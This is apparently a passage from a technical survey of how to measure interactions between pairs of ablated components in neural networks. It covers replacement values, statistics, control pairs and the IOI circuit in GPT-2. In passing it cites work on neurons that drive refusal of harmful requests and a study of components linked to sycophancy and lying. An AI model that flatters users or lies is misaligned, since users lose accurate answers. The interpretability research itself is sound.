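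Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured $E$ itself under two replacements on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Mean ablation replaced an MLP layer's output with its average over prompts whose starting year ended in 01. Resampling replaced it with the layer's output on the matching 01 prompt. For all six pairs among the first four MLP layers, $E$ had the same sign under both replacements, but its size differed by up to about half. For the second and fourth layers, $E$ was −0.039 under mean ablation and −0.057 under resampling. Both replacements came from the same set of prompts, so this was a mild test of whether $E$ depends on the choice of replacement.

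### Partial suppression and edits to the weights

Partial suppression scales a component down, for instance to half its normal strength. This tests how the network responds to a weakened component, and it keeps the network closer to its usual states than removing the component entirely.

Weight-space ablation changes the model's parameters, so it tests how a model without those weights would behave on any input. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that removing a direction from a component's output weights has exactly the same effect as removing the corresponding part of its activity and recomputing everything downstream. In small trained transformers, the two procedures differed by at most 0.000008 logits, which is rounding error. Setting all of a head's output weights to zero is therefore zero ablation at every position in the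 text, with the same risk of pushing later layers into unfamiliar states. Using the average weight instead of zero makes little difference, because that average is usually close to zero. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights with the mean of the whole matrix disturbed the output almost exactly as much as zeroing them.

Editing a weight affects the computation at every position, but nearly all of the resulting damage can come from one position. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) zeroed one row of weights in GENERator, a model that generates DNA sequences, and the loss rose from 6.385 to 8.754. Removing the row's contribution at only the first position raised the loss to 8.722, while removing it at every other position left the loss at 6.386. If two components matter at different positions, a test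 that edits their weights may make both seem to matter everywhere.

Patching and ablation can also give different results for a component's importance even when components don't interact. In Khemais's additive model, patching replaces a component's contribution on the current prompt with its contribution on the other prompt, while ablation removes the current contribution. Suppose a component contributes −0.5 on the current prompt and +1 on the other, and the decision changes if the score rises by more than 1. Patching changes the decision because it raises the score by 1.5, while ablation raises the score by only 0.5 and leaves the decision unchanged.

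### Ablating the wrong numbers

Some ablations fail to isolate a component. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 attention heads produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins them into a list of 768, multiplies the list by an output matrix, and adds the result, also 768 numbers long, to the residual stream. The matrix mixes the heads, so every number in the result can contain contributions from all 12. To ablate one head, the experimenter has to zero its 64 numbers before the multiplication.

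Huang found existing code that zeroed 64 numbers after the heads' outputs had been combined. The code ran without errors and changed the model's predictions, but it removed part of all 12 heads' output instead of one head's output. On the word-copying task described earlier, the effects it assigned to the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct effects, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. The correlation was 0.001 in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model. With this error, $E$ would measure the interaction between two arbitrary slices of the residual stream.

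Checking whole layers would not reveal the mistake, because zeroing all 12 heads has nearly the same effect whether it is done before or after the matrix. Huang's code includes a more direct test, which confirms that the ablation zeroes only the requested head's part of the matrix's input and that undoing it restores the original output exactly.

### Combinations that never occur

Replacement values that are each realistic can form an unrealistic combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If a network's normal states, described by two numbers, fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the origin and outside the disc.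 A joint ablation can also produce an unrealistic state if it takes A's replacement from one prompt and B's from another, so both replacements should come from the same prompt.

Leaving the normal range is harmless if later layers are unaffected by the difference, but it is a serious problem if it activates pathways that the network never uses on real inputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. Among interventions that produced the intended pronoun, distance from the nearest normal state was worse than chance at identifying the ones that worked through a planted pathway.

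Liu and Chen got better results from a check further downstream. They limited later neurons to their range on normal prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but much less well when only their combination was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one optimised patching method's successes on a subject–verb agreement task depended on them. The same check would suit a joint ablation. If $E$ shrinks sharply under these limits, the interaction depends on activity that the model does not normally show.

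### Why joint effects fail to add

Counterfactual patching can run in two directions. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces one component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores the component's clean output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the two measure different effects, and that the difference between those effects is an interaction.

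Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one and $M$ the component. Write $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the outcome when the model runs on $a$ but $M$ takes its output from $a'$. The noising effect is $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$ and the denoising effect is $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$. Subtracting the second from the first gives a combination of four runs,

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

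This is a double-ablation experiment in which the second "component" is the rest of the network, or more exactly everything that reaches later layers without passing through $M$. Both components are intact in the clean run and corrupted in the corrupted run. Noising corrupts only $M$, while denoising leaves everything except $M$ corrupted. Substituting these outcomes into the definition of epistasis gives $E = -\text{INT}$. The effects of noising and denoising can differ greatly in size. For one head that copies the right name in the IOI task, noising lowered the logit difference by 0.29, while denoising raised it by 2.58.

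This result is the source of the curvature formula used earlier for two heads in one layer. For a component and the rest of the network, the formula is

$$E = -\,\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B, \qquad \bar{H} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \nabla^2\Psi\,(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)\,ds\,dt.$$

Here $z'$ is the residual stream in the corrupted run, at the point where $M$ writes to it. The displacement $\delta_M = M(a) - M(a')$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything else that arrives at that point. The function $\Psi$ is the rest of the computation, from the residual stream to the outcome. Its Hessian, $\nabla^2\Psi$, is a square table of second derivatives, which describe how the outcome's sensitivity to one number in the stream changes as another changes. The four runs are the corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$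 and $\delta_B$, and $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian averaged over that parallelogram as $s$ and $t$ go from 0 to 1. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number.

As before, $E$ is zero if $\Psi$ is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream), however large the displacements. It is also zero if either displacement is zero. Otherwise, its size is at most the largest curvature in the parallelogram multiplied by the lengths of both displacements, so similar prompts should give small interactions.

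Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all the attention heads in a model twice, first by their noising effects and then by their denoising effects. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical.

| Task | Difference between prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
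| Gender bias | One gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Interactions are nearly absent in many of the artificial networks that researchers use to check interpretability methods. For example, Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Two changes can therefore interact only if some operation uses both, for example by comparing two counts. An epistasis test that finds no interactions in these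 networks may be working correctly, so they are a poor place to check whether it can detect them.

### Interaction within a block and across layers

The curvature formula treats everything after a component as one function. Khemais examines one part of that function, the MLP layer in the same block as an ablated head. This layer reads the residual stream just after the head writes to it. Let $r$ be the stream that the MLP layer reads, $\eta$ the head's contribution to it, and $g(r)$ the MLP layer's output. Ablating the head changes that output to $g(r - \eta)$. Khemais proves that the change is linear in $\eta$, plus a remainder that grows at most with the square of $\eta$'s length.

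His "interaction" is the gap between the edited network and a prediction that holds the MLP layer's output fixed, which differs from $E$. It is zero when only the MLP layer is ablated, because nothing upstream has changed, but it is usually nonzero when only the head is ablated. For $E$, suppose that the block feeds the answer's score directly through a linear function $\psi$, and that the experimenter zeroes the outputs of the head and the whole MLP layer. The damages are then $\psi(\eta) + \psi(g(r)) - \psi(g(r-\eta))$ for the head, $\psi(g(r))$ for the MLP layer, and $\psi(\eta) + \psi(g(r))$ for both. Therefore

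$$E = \psi(g(r - \eta)) - \psi(g(r)).$$

$E$ is the change in the MLP layer's contribution when the head is removed. It is negative if the MLP layer was amplifying the head's signal and positive if the layer was counteracting that signal.

Such effects can be strong. One of Khemais's small transformers had learned to answer questions in two formats. Removing selected directions from one head's output made the model give a particular wrong answer to 93% of questions in the first format. Removing directions from the MLP layer in the same block as well brought accuracy in that format back to 99.7%, but made the model answer 97.7% of questions in the second format incorrectly.

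For components in two different layers, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* imagines a dial for each ablation. Let $F(u, v)$ be the outcome with the earlier ablation at strength $u$ and the later one at strength $v$, where 0 means intact and 1 means fully ablated. Then

$$E = -\iint_{[0,1]^2} \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial u\,\partial v}\;du\,dv.$$

The mixed derivative measures how much perturbing one component changes the effect of perturbing the other. It arises because ablating the earlier component changes the later one's input. Ablating the later component cannot change the earlier one's input, but it can block a route by which the earlier one affects the answer.

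These results show where the interaction arises but don't predict its size or sign. The paper derives a limit on how strongly an attention head can respond to a change in its input, but when calculated from weights alone, this limit is typically more than 100,000 times larger than the measured response. The paper also finds no simple rule for the sign. In 18 ablations spanning several layers of the small transformers, the median cross-layer interaction was 0.59 logits, about twice the within-block median of 0.31, and the two effects often partly cancelled.

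The same paper measured interactions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on IOI prompts with five pairs of names. For each pair of names, a search found six components that carried the answer. Three of the five sets included both a head and an MLP layer, and zeroing the first head and first MLP layer in each of these sets gave interactions of 7%, 12% and 33% of the summed sizes of the single effects. Each head was in a different layer from the MLP it was paired with, so the measurements do not test the within-block theorem. They show that interaction occurs in an ordinary pretrained model, but three pairs of components under zero ablation give little idea of its typical size.

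### How the perturbation creates or hides epistasis

Even with the model, prompt and outcome fixed, the choice of replacement value can change both the sign and the size of $E$. Let A be the invented head from the start of this section, and let B be a second head in the same layer that also averages 10 and writes in the same direction. On the current prompt, A is 11 and B is 9. Suppose the outcome has a constant second derivative $c$ in that direction, so that $E = -c\,\delta_A\delta_B$. Zero ablation shifts the heads by −11 and −9, which gives $E = -99c$. Mean ablation shifts them by −1 and +1, which gives $E = +c$.

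Under mean ablation, the average $E$ over many prompts is $-c$ times the covariance of the two heads' outputs, which measures how far they vary together. If they vary independently, this average is zero no matter how curved the network is. Zero ablation adds $-c$ times the product of the heads' mean outputs, here $-100c$. Two heads with large, constant outputs can therefore interact strongly under zero ablation and not at all under mean ablation.

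The measured interaction also depends on the strength of the perturbation. Tzanakakis and colleagues ablated two rows of weights in DNABERT-2, another model of DNA. Zeroing them separately raised the loss by 0.0218 and 0.0064, but zeroing both raised it by 2.0400, so $E = 2.0118$. When they halved the weights instead, $E$ was 0.0528. If the loss had constant curvature, halving both displacements would have cut $E$ to a quarter, about 0.50, but it fell to about one thirty-eighth. Most of the interaction therefore appears only as the rows approach complete removal. The researchers warn that a network can fail in strongly nonlinear ways near that point. The positive $E$ at half strength suggests that the rows also interact closer to normal operation, though far more weakly.

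The choice of prompts can hide an interaction. Swapping the two names in an IOI sentence leaves a repeated name in the same positions, so the output of heads that detect the repetition barely changes. None of the circuit's four induction heads, which help locate the repeated name, ranks among the top 26 heads when noising uses swapped names, but one ranks second when it uses unrelated names. A value of $E$ near zero with swapped names may therefore mean only that the experiment barely perturbed the two components.

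Matched prompts are a good default when the task allows them, as long as they differ in what the components are supposed to detect. Mean ablation is reasonable when the task doesn't allow them, and zero ablation suits questions about pruning. It is worth recording how far each ablation moves the component's output, and repeating the test with a second replacement value and at half strength. An interaction that appears only under full zero ablation may still matter to someone pruning the model, but it is weak evidence about how the components work together on ordinary inputs.

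## Measuring one pair in four runs

Once the scale and the replacement value are settled, testing one pair takes six steps.

1. Write down the outcome, the perturbation and its strength, the inputs, and the rule for how independent effects should combine.
2. Run the model on every input in four states: intact, A ablated, B ablated, and both ablated. Keep the inputs and replacement values the same throughout, and restore the model between states.
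3. Compute $E$ separately for each input.
4. Average over the inputs, but keep the individual values.
5. Attach an interval that reflects how much the average could change with a different sample of inputs.
6. Run the same test on control pairs, and see where the pair of interest falls among them.

For input $i$, putting the four outcomes into the definition of $E$ gives

$$E_i = M_{A,i} + M_{B,i} - M_{0,i} - M_{AB,i}.$$

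Failing to restore the model between runs can look like an interaction. If A is still missing during the run that should remove only B, the measured $d_B$ is really $d_{AB}$, and $E$ comes out as $-d_A$. Tzanakakis and colleagues checked for this after finding two rows of weights in the language model SmolLM2 whose damages nearly cancelled. They repeated the measurements with separately written code and remeasured the intact loss after every restoration. The results were the same, and the intact loss matched to ten significant figures.

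### Two weight rows in DNABERT-2

The same researchers' DNABERT-2 pair, introduced earlier, illustrates the procedure. DNABERT-2 learns to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences. Both rows are in the layer 9 MLP, and each determines what that MLP writes to a single number in the residual stream. They came from a fixed set of ten "high-gain" rows, whose outputs are unusually large.

The inputs were 256 stretches of the human genome, each 600 bases long. The researchers hid the same 15% of the tokens, 4,453 in all, in every state. The outcome was the average loss on the hidden tokens, so damage is a rise in loss.

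| State | Rise in loss | Fall in the typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Row 264 zeroed | 0.0218 | 2.2% |
| Row 294 zeroed | 0.0064 | 0.6% |
| Both, if the effects added | 0.0282 | 2.8% |
| Both, as measured | 2.0400 | 87% |

The joint damage is 72 times the sum of the single damages, and $E = 2.0400 - 0.0218 - 0.0064 = 2.0118$. Tzanakakis and colleagues call $E$ epistasis and define it the same way. Anyone ranking rows by their single damages would have dismissed both rows.

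At half strength, $E$ was still positive but only 0.0528. It therefore grew roughly as the fifth power of the perturbation's strength between half and full strength, whereas with constant curvature it would grow as the square.

Two points are too few to tell whether $E$ climbs steadily or jumps at some threshold. The rise might occur because the rows back each other up and can compensate for half the loss but not all of it, or because removing both pushes later layers into a state that never occurs on real DNA. Runs at several strengths between half and full would show where $E$ rises, and replacing each row's output with its average would help to separate the two explanations.

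### Why the four runs should share their inputs

$E$ is often a small difference between large, variable numbers. In a hypothetical example, suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts in each of the four states. With a different set of 100 prompts for each state, the standard error of $E$ would be 0.3, large enough to hide most of the interactions discussed so far. If all four states use the same 100 prompts, and the outcomes in any two states have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error falls to 0.07. It falls because a prompt that is easy for the intact model is usually still fairly easy after an ablation, and this shared variation cancels in $E$.

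The same reasoning applies to randomly drawn replacement values. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, call the shared version "diamond sampling", because the four states form a diamond when drawn as a diagram of subsets. They also worked out when it helps. Let $V$ with a subscript be the variance of the outcome in each state, and let $K$ be the number of draws per state. With independent draws, the variance of the estimated $E$ is $(V_0 + V_A + V_B + V_{AB})/K$. With shared draws it is

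$$\frac{1}{K}\left[V_0 + V_A + V_B + V_{AB} - 2\left(\Sigma_{\text{adj}} - \Sigma_{\text{diag}}\right)\right],$$

where

$$\Sigma_{\text{adj}} = \text{Cov}(M_0, M_A) + \text{Cov}(M_0, M_B) + \text{Cov}(M_A, M_{AB}) + \text{Cov}(M_B, M_{AB}),$$

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \text{Cov}(M_0, M_{AB}) + \text{Cov}(M_A, M_B).$$

Sharing therefore lowers the variance exactly when $\Sigma_{\text{adj}}$, the sum over pairs of states that differ in one component, is larger than $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$, the sum over pairs that differ in two. If all four variances equal $V$ and all six correlations equal $\rho$, the variance with sharing is $4V(1-\rho)/K$, so sharing lowers the variance whenever $\rho$ is positive.

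Sharing can raise the variance when a second change tends to undo the first. The standard example is XOR, a function whose output is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Flipping one input changes the output and flipping a second changes it back, so states two changes apart can resemble each other more than neighbouring states do. In a small network trained on three-input XOR, sharing raised the variance by about 15%, but on another synthetic data set it cut the variance by a factor of 3.6.

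For ten attention heads on the IOI task, the condition held for all 45 pairs, and Aghilar and colleagues report that sharing cut the variance by a median factor of 886. Sharing is unlikely to help an ordinary four-run test that much. They used mean ablation, so the replacement values did not vary. The variation came from which of the other eight heads were also ablated, and the unshared estimate used a different random selection of those heads for each of its four terms, which few experimenters would do when testing a single pair. The result confirms the algebra on a real model, but the gain from sharing prompts has to be measured on the prompts used in the test.

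### Intervals over inputs

A network with fixed weights gives the same outcome, apart from rounding, whenever it runs on the same input with the same replacement values, whereas a yeast strain's growth rate varies between measurements. Each $E_i$ is therefore close to exact, and the uncertainty in the average comes from the choice of inputs, and from the choice of replacement values if those are random.

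A bootstrap estimates this uncertainty. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original inputs, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average $E$. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. Each draw must keep all four outcomes for an input together, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

The resampling unit should be whatever varies independently. IOI prompts often come from a few sentence templates filled with different names, and a thousand prompts from 15 templates may carry little more information about new sentences than 15 prompts would. Resampling whole templates is then safer. For DNABERT-2, Tzanakakis and colleagues resampled the 16 batches in which they had run the sequences. With only 16 units, this kind of bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow, which could matter for an $E$ of 0.05 but hardly matters for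 one of 2.01.

Effects vary a lot between prompts. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the damage averaged 3.68, with a 95% interval of ±0.15 even with 1,000 prompt pairs. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 between prompts. The $E$ of a single pair should usually vary less. If its standard deviation were 0.5, 1,000 independent prompts would give an interval of about ±0.03. The three head–MLP interactions from *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* each came from one input, so they have no such interval.

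### Control pairs

An interval that excludes zero shows that a pair interacts on average over inputs like these. Many pairs may interact, so showing that two components have a special relationship also requires comparing them with other pairs.

Random pairs can make this comparison too easy. *ApproxBrain* (2026) tested pairs of neurons in a simulated nervous system whose connections follow a biological wiring diagram. Two neurons from a known circuit had an $E$ of −0.89, because removing either one destroyed performance on the task. For 24 random pairs elsewhere in the network, $E$ was exactly zero, because removing those neurons, singly or together, changed nothing. These pairs rule out a fault in the measurement, but they don't show whether −0.89 is unusual among pairs of neurons that affect performance.

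Better controls match the tested components in layer, number, size and effect. Huang did this for single heads, and the same design works for pairs. The five heads that mattered most for copying words were concentrated in the first two layers, where ablating any head might be unusually disruptive. Huang therefore drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets that excluded the original five but had the same number of heads from each layer. The mean damage per head was 0.412 nats for the original five, 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched sets. None of the control sets reached 0.412. If $k$ of $B$ control draws match or exceed the tested value, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, here 1/1,001.

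A control row's size can matter as much as its layer. Tzanakakis and colleagues found that random rows had only 3–8% of the magnitude of their high-gain rows, by a measure calculated from the weights. They added a second set of controls, the five largest other rows in the same layer. In 19 of 22 models, zeroing the high-gain row still did more damage than zeroing the median row of this set. These were also tests of single rows. For the DNABERT-2 pair, the controls should match on both single damage and the amount they shift the residual stream. Both single damages are tiny, so most control pairs matched on damage alone would be inert.

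*Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the three main name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the right name to the output, and ranks the other heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grows. A documented backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. For a control, the researchers picked, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the name-movers in damage, depth and the size of the change in the output. They chose these sets on one group of prompts and tested them on another. When a matched set was removed instead of the name-movers, the figure fell to 40%, no better than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of those particular heads and not to an equally strong disturbance elsewhere.

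### Screening many pairs

If none of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs of heads interacted, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 515 false positives. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in that field, lists screening thousands of neurons as one of the interpretability tasks that need multiple-testing methods.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving a threshold of about 0.000005 here. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. To keep that share at or below 5% among $m$ tests, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and reports the first $k$ results. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied it to 18 tests, which combined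 six models with three ways of intervening on components linked to sycophancy and lying. Fourteen tests passed, and two of the four that failed came from a model whose outcome was already at its ceiling, which no correction for multiple tests can fix.

P-values from control draws are too coarse for a large screen. A thousand draws can't give a p-value below about 0.001, and passing the Bonferroni threshold would take about 206,000 draws, 20 times the number of pairs in the model. A screen has to either use p-values from the variation between inputs or reduce the number of pairs before formally comparing them with controls.

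Selecting the pairs with the largest measured $E$ biases their estimates upward, because those values are partly due to chance errors. If no pair interacted and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest of 10,296 estimates would still lie nearly four standard errors above zero on average. Choosing pairs on one set of inputs and measuring them on another avoids this bias. Huang split 200 copying examples in half before measuring any head, chose the five heads on one half, and took the figure of 0.412 from the other.

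A second sample can also weaken a result that looked promising. Huang tested whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The difference was 0.139 nats ($p = 0.078$) in the main run but only 0.056 ($p = 0.274$) in a larger run planned in advance.

Researchers often look at some results, test a few more pairs, and stop when the results seem clear. An ordinary 95% interval is calculated as if the sample size did not depend on the results. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes "anytime-valid" intervals, which keep their stated coverage however often the researcher checks the data. These intervals are generally wider than ordinary ones.

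How the pairs are chosen also limits what the result can show. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites tests of 20 pairs of features in a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. All 20 pairs were sub-additive, with a median ratio of 0.74. Both features in every pair belonged to the same biological pathway, so the tests cannot show whether sharing a pathway matters or whether most pairs in the model would behave the same way.

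### Pair ablations in Llama and Qwen

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the MLP neurons that make a model refuse harmful requests, and found far less interaction than DNABERT-2 showed. Their outcome was the average logit of words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of words that begin compliance, such as "Sure". They ablated 184 pairs drawn from the 30 top-ranked neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs from the top 20 in Qwen3-4B, using 16 prompts. In each pair, one neuron was in an earlier layer than the other.

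For each prompt, Liu and colleagues added up the interactions of all the pairs and checked whether this sum correlated with the shortfall left by adding the single-neuron effects, as it should if pairwise interactions explain the shortfall. The correlation across prompts was 0.20 in Llama and 0.18 in Qwen. The largest interactions were between neurons in nearby late layers, such as layers 25 and 27 in Llama. They concluded that the interactions were noisy and did not form a coherent correction, so adding up single effects was a reasonable first approximation.

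Sixteen prompts are too few to rule out a correlation. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.20 in a sample of that size runs from about −0.33 to 0.63. The sum could also be small because strong pairwise interactions of opposite sign cancel.

Their other test is better evidence that the interactions are small, at least in Qwen3-4B. They measured $|E|/|d_{AB}|$ for pairs in which at least one neuron had a clear effect of its own. The average in Qwen3-4B was 0.022, compared with 0.99 for the DNABERT-2 pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.064 for pairs in the same layer and 0.259 for pairs in different layers. In two other Qwen models, the effects of single neurons were so small that the ratio measured mostly noise.

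Changes to two components in the same layer can have a non-additive effect even if neither component affects the other, because later layers can respond nonlinearly to the sum of the changes, as the curvature formula implies. Liu and colleagues argue that neurons in the same layer must be exactly additive because neither feeds the other, but the DNABERT-2 rows are in the same layer and are very far from additive. Seven of the fifteen neurons tested in Llama-3.1-8B were in its last layer, where only the final normalisation step can still make the result nonlinear, so the formula would predict near-additivity among those seven.

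The two studies also ablated different parts of the MLP's output matrix, which has a column for each neuron and a row for each number in the residual stream. One study zeroed columns, each of which silences a single neuron among thousands. The DNABERT-2 study zeroed rows with unusually large outputs, and zeroing a row stops the whole MLP from writing to one number. Both studies removed their components completely, but the row ablations probably shifted the residual stream much further in the affected direction, and the interaction between two ablations grows with the product of their shifts.

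The selection of pairs widened the gap between these results. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated individual contributions to refusal, and for the Qwen3-4B average they kept only pairs with a clear single effect. That filter would exclude a pair of perfect backups, because removing either one alone does no damage. Their results describe typical pairs of individually important neurons, whereas Tzanakakis and colleagues describe their own result as proof that such an interaction exists in one model. Strong interactions could be rare and still matter a great deal where they occur.

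### Averages that hide an interaction

A pair of components can interact on every input and still have an average $E$ of zero. If $E$ is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, one component acts as a backup for the other in some prompts and depends on it in the rest, and these effects cancel in the average.

Mean ablation makes such cancellation likely. In the earlier example of two heads in one layer, where $E_i = -c\,\delta_A\delta_B$, the average $E$ is zero whenever the heads vary independently, but the individual values need not be small. If both deviations are also normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the average absolute value of $E$ is $0.64c$. Adding more prompts would only narrow the interval around zero.

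The spread of the individual values reveals the interaction, so a report should give their standard deviation and the share that are positive. This spread reflects real differences between inputs when the replacement values are fixed, but random replacement values add noise to it, which also inflates the average of $|E|$. To avoid this inflation, the researcher can measure $E$ twice on each input with independent replacement values, multiply the two results, and average the products. The noise cancels on average, so the result estimates the mean square of the true $E$.

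If the inputs fall into natural groups, it is better to name the groups in advance and report $E$ for each. IOI prompts come in two forms, depending on whether the repeated name appears first or second in the opening clause. Aghilar and colleagues averaged the logit difference over both forms before calculating any interaction. If a pair of heads had an $E$ of +0.3 for one form and −0.3 for the other, $E$ would average to zero over an equal mixture, and the pair would look additive.

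## Reading the sign of the result

A positive $E$ suggests that two components act as backups for each other, and a negative $E$ suggests that one depends on the other. Both readings rest on an analogy with simple switches and have exceptions.

### Signs from simple switches

Suppose A and B can each be on or off, both are on in the intact network, and ablation turns a component off. In an OR switch, the outcome is 1 if at least one of them is on. Ablating either one alone causes no damage and ablating both causes damage of 1, so $E = 1 - 0 - 0 = +1$. In an AND switch, the outcome is 1 only if both are on. Ablating A, B or both causes the same damage of 1, so $E = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. If each component adds 1 to the outcome, the damages are 1, 1 and 2, so $E = 2 - 1 - 1 = 0$.

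| Rule | Intact | A off | B off | Both off | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A adds 1 and B adds 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A adds 2 and B cancels half of it | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +1 |

In the last row, B does harm only while A is working. Once A is gone, B has nothing to interfere with, so removing B no longer helps. $E$ is +1, the same as for OR, although B is not a backup for A. The damage from removing B alone, $d_B$, distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 for OR and −1 here.

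Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when a component is on and 0 when it is off. Any rule for two switches then has the form

$$y = c_0 + c_A a + c_B b + c_{AB}\,ab,$$

and putting its four values into the definition gives $E = -c_{AB}$. So $E$ picks out the product term and ignores the rest. OR is $a + b - ab$, and AND is $ab$. Real components are rarely all-or-nothing, so a measured $E$ shows which switch a pair resembles more, not that it is one.

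### Pairs with known relations

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built small synthetic networks in which the correct signs are known. Each network has 24 components, including three "redundant" pairs, which keep a module working if either member survives, and three "complementary" pairs, which do so only if both members survive. Damage is the mean squared change in the output probability, divided by that probability's variance in the intact network.

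If losing a whole module does damage $c$, a redundant pair should have $E = +c$ and a complementary pair $E = -c$. A different damage measure would change $c$ but not the signs, because each module is either working or not. Before the main experiments began, an audit confirmed that the pairs in every network behaved as designed. This confirms the arithmetic of the switches but is not evidence that trained networks contain them. Tomaszewski's interaction measure has the same formula as $E$, so its signs need no conversion, but he calls the negative pairs "synergistic".

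Inferring the signs without measuring every pair was harder. Tomaszewski trained a predictor on 88 interventions per network, including joint ablations of 56 of the 276 possible pairs. Across 20 networks, the predictor recovered the sign of 58 of the 60 redundant pairs but only 18.3% of the complementary pairs.

The same networks contain a kind of spare that $E$ should not detect. In a "replaceable" pair, one component works while an identical one sits idle, and the idle one does the job only if the experimenter substitutes it for the other. Removing the working component does damage, removing the idle one does none, and removing both does the same damage as removing the working one alone. $E$ is therefore zero, because the test detects a backup only if it takes over without being substituted in.

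### Heads in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small offers a test on a trained model because researchers had already worked out what its heads do. Nine heads detect that a name occurs twice and pass on its position. They feed four S-Inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, the repeated name), which steer the Name Movers away from that name. The three Name Movers, L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), L9H6 and L10H0, copy the other name to the output. *ObserverBench* (2026) also lists eight Backup Name Movers and two Negative Name Movers, L10H7 and L11H10, which work against the right answer.

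If the S-Inhibition heads depend on the output of the nine earlier heads, the AND reading predicts a negative $E$ for each of the 36 pairs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured $E$ for every pair on 1,000 pairs of prompts, replacing each head's output with its output on a prompt with unrelated names. All 36 values were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503 in logit difference, and every 95% interval excluded zero. The weakest effects are too small to matter in practice. The pairs share heads, so they are not 36 independent confirmations, although a single exception would have been easy to find.

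The Negative Name Movers also depend on the S-Inhibition heads, yet $E$ is positive for all eight of these pairs. Removing L10H7, a Negative Name Mover, from the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25. Removing it after the S-Inhibition head L8H6 is already gone raises the logit difference by only 0.62. As damages these are −1.25 and −0.62, so $E = +0.63$. This is a weaker version of the last row of the table of switches. Serial dependence gives a negative $E$ when the dependent component is useful, but the sign reverses here because the dependent component lowers the logit difference.

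The results for the reputed backups are mixed.

| Head | Damage with Name Movers present | Damage with all three Name Movers gone | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |

L10H2 has little effect until the Name Movers are removed, as expected of a backup head. L11H2 hinders the task when the Name Movers are present and helps when they are removed. Because its effect changes sign, no increasing rescaling of the logit difference could remove the interaction. The effects of L10H6 and L11H9 increase by smaller amounts, 0.10 and 0.07. L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10 have about the same effect with or without the Name Movers ($|E| \le 0.02$).

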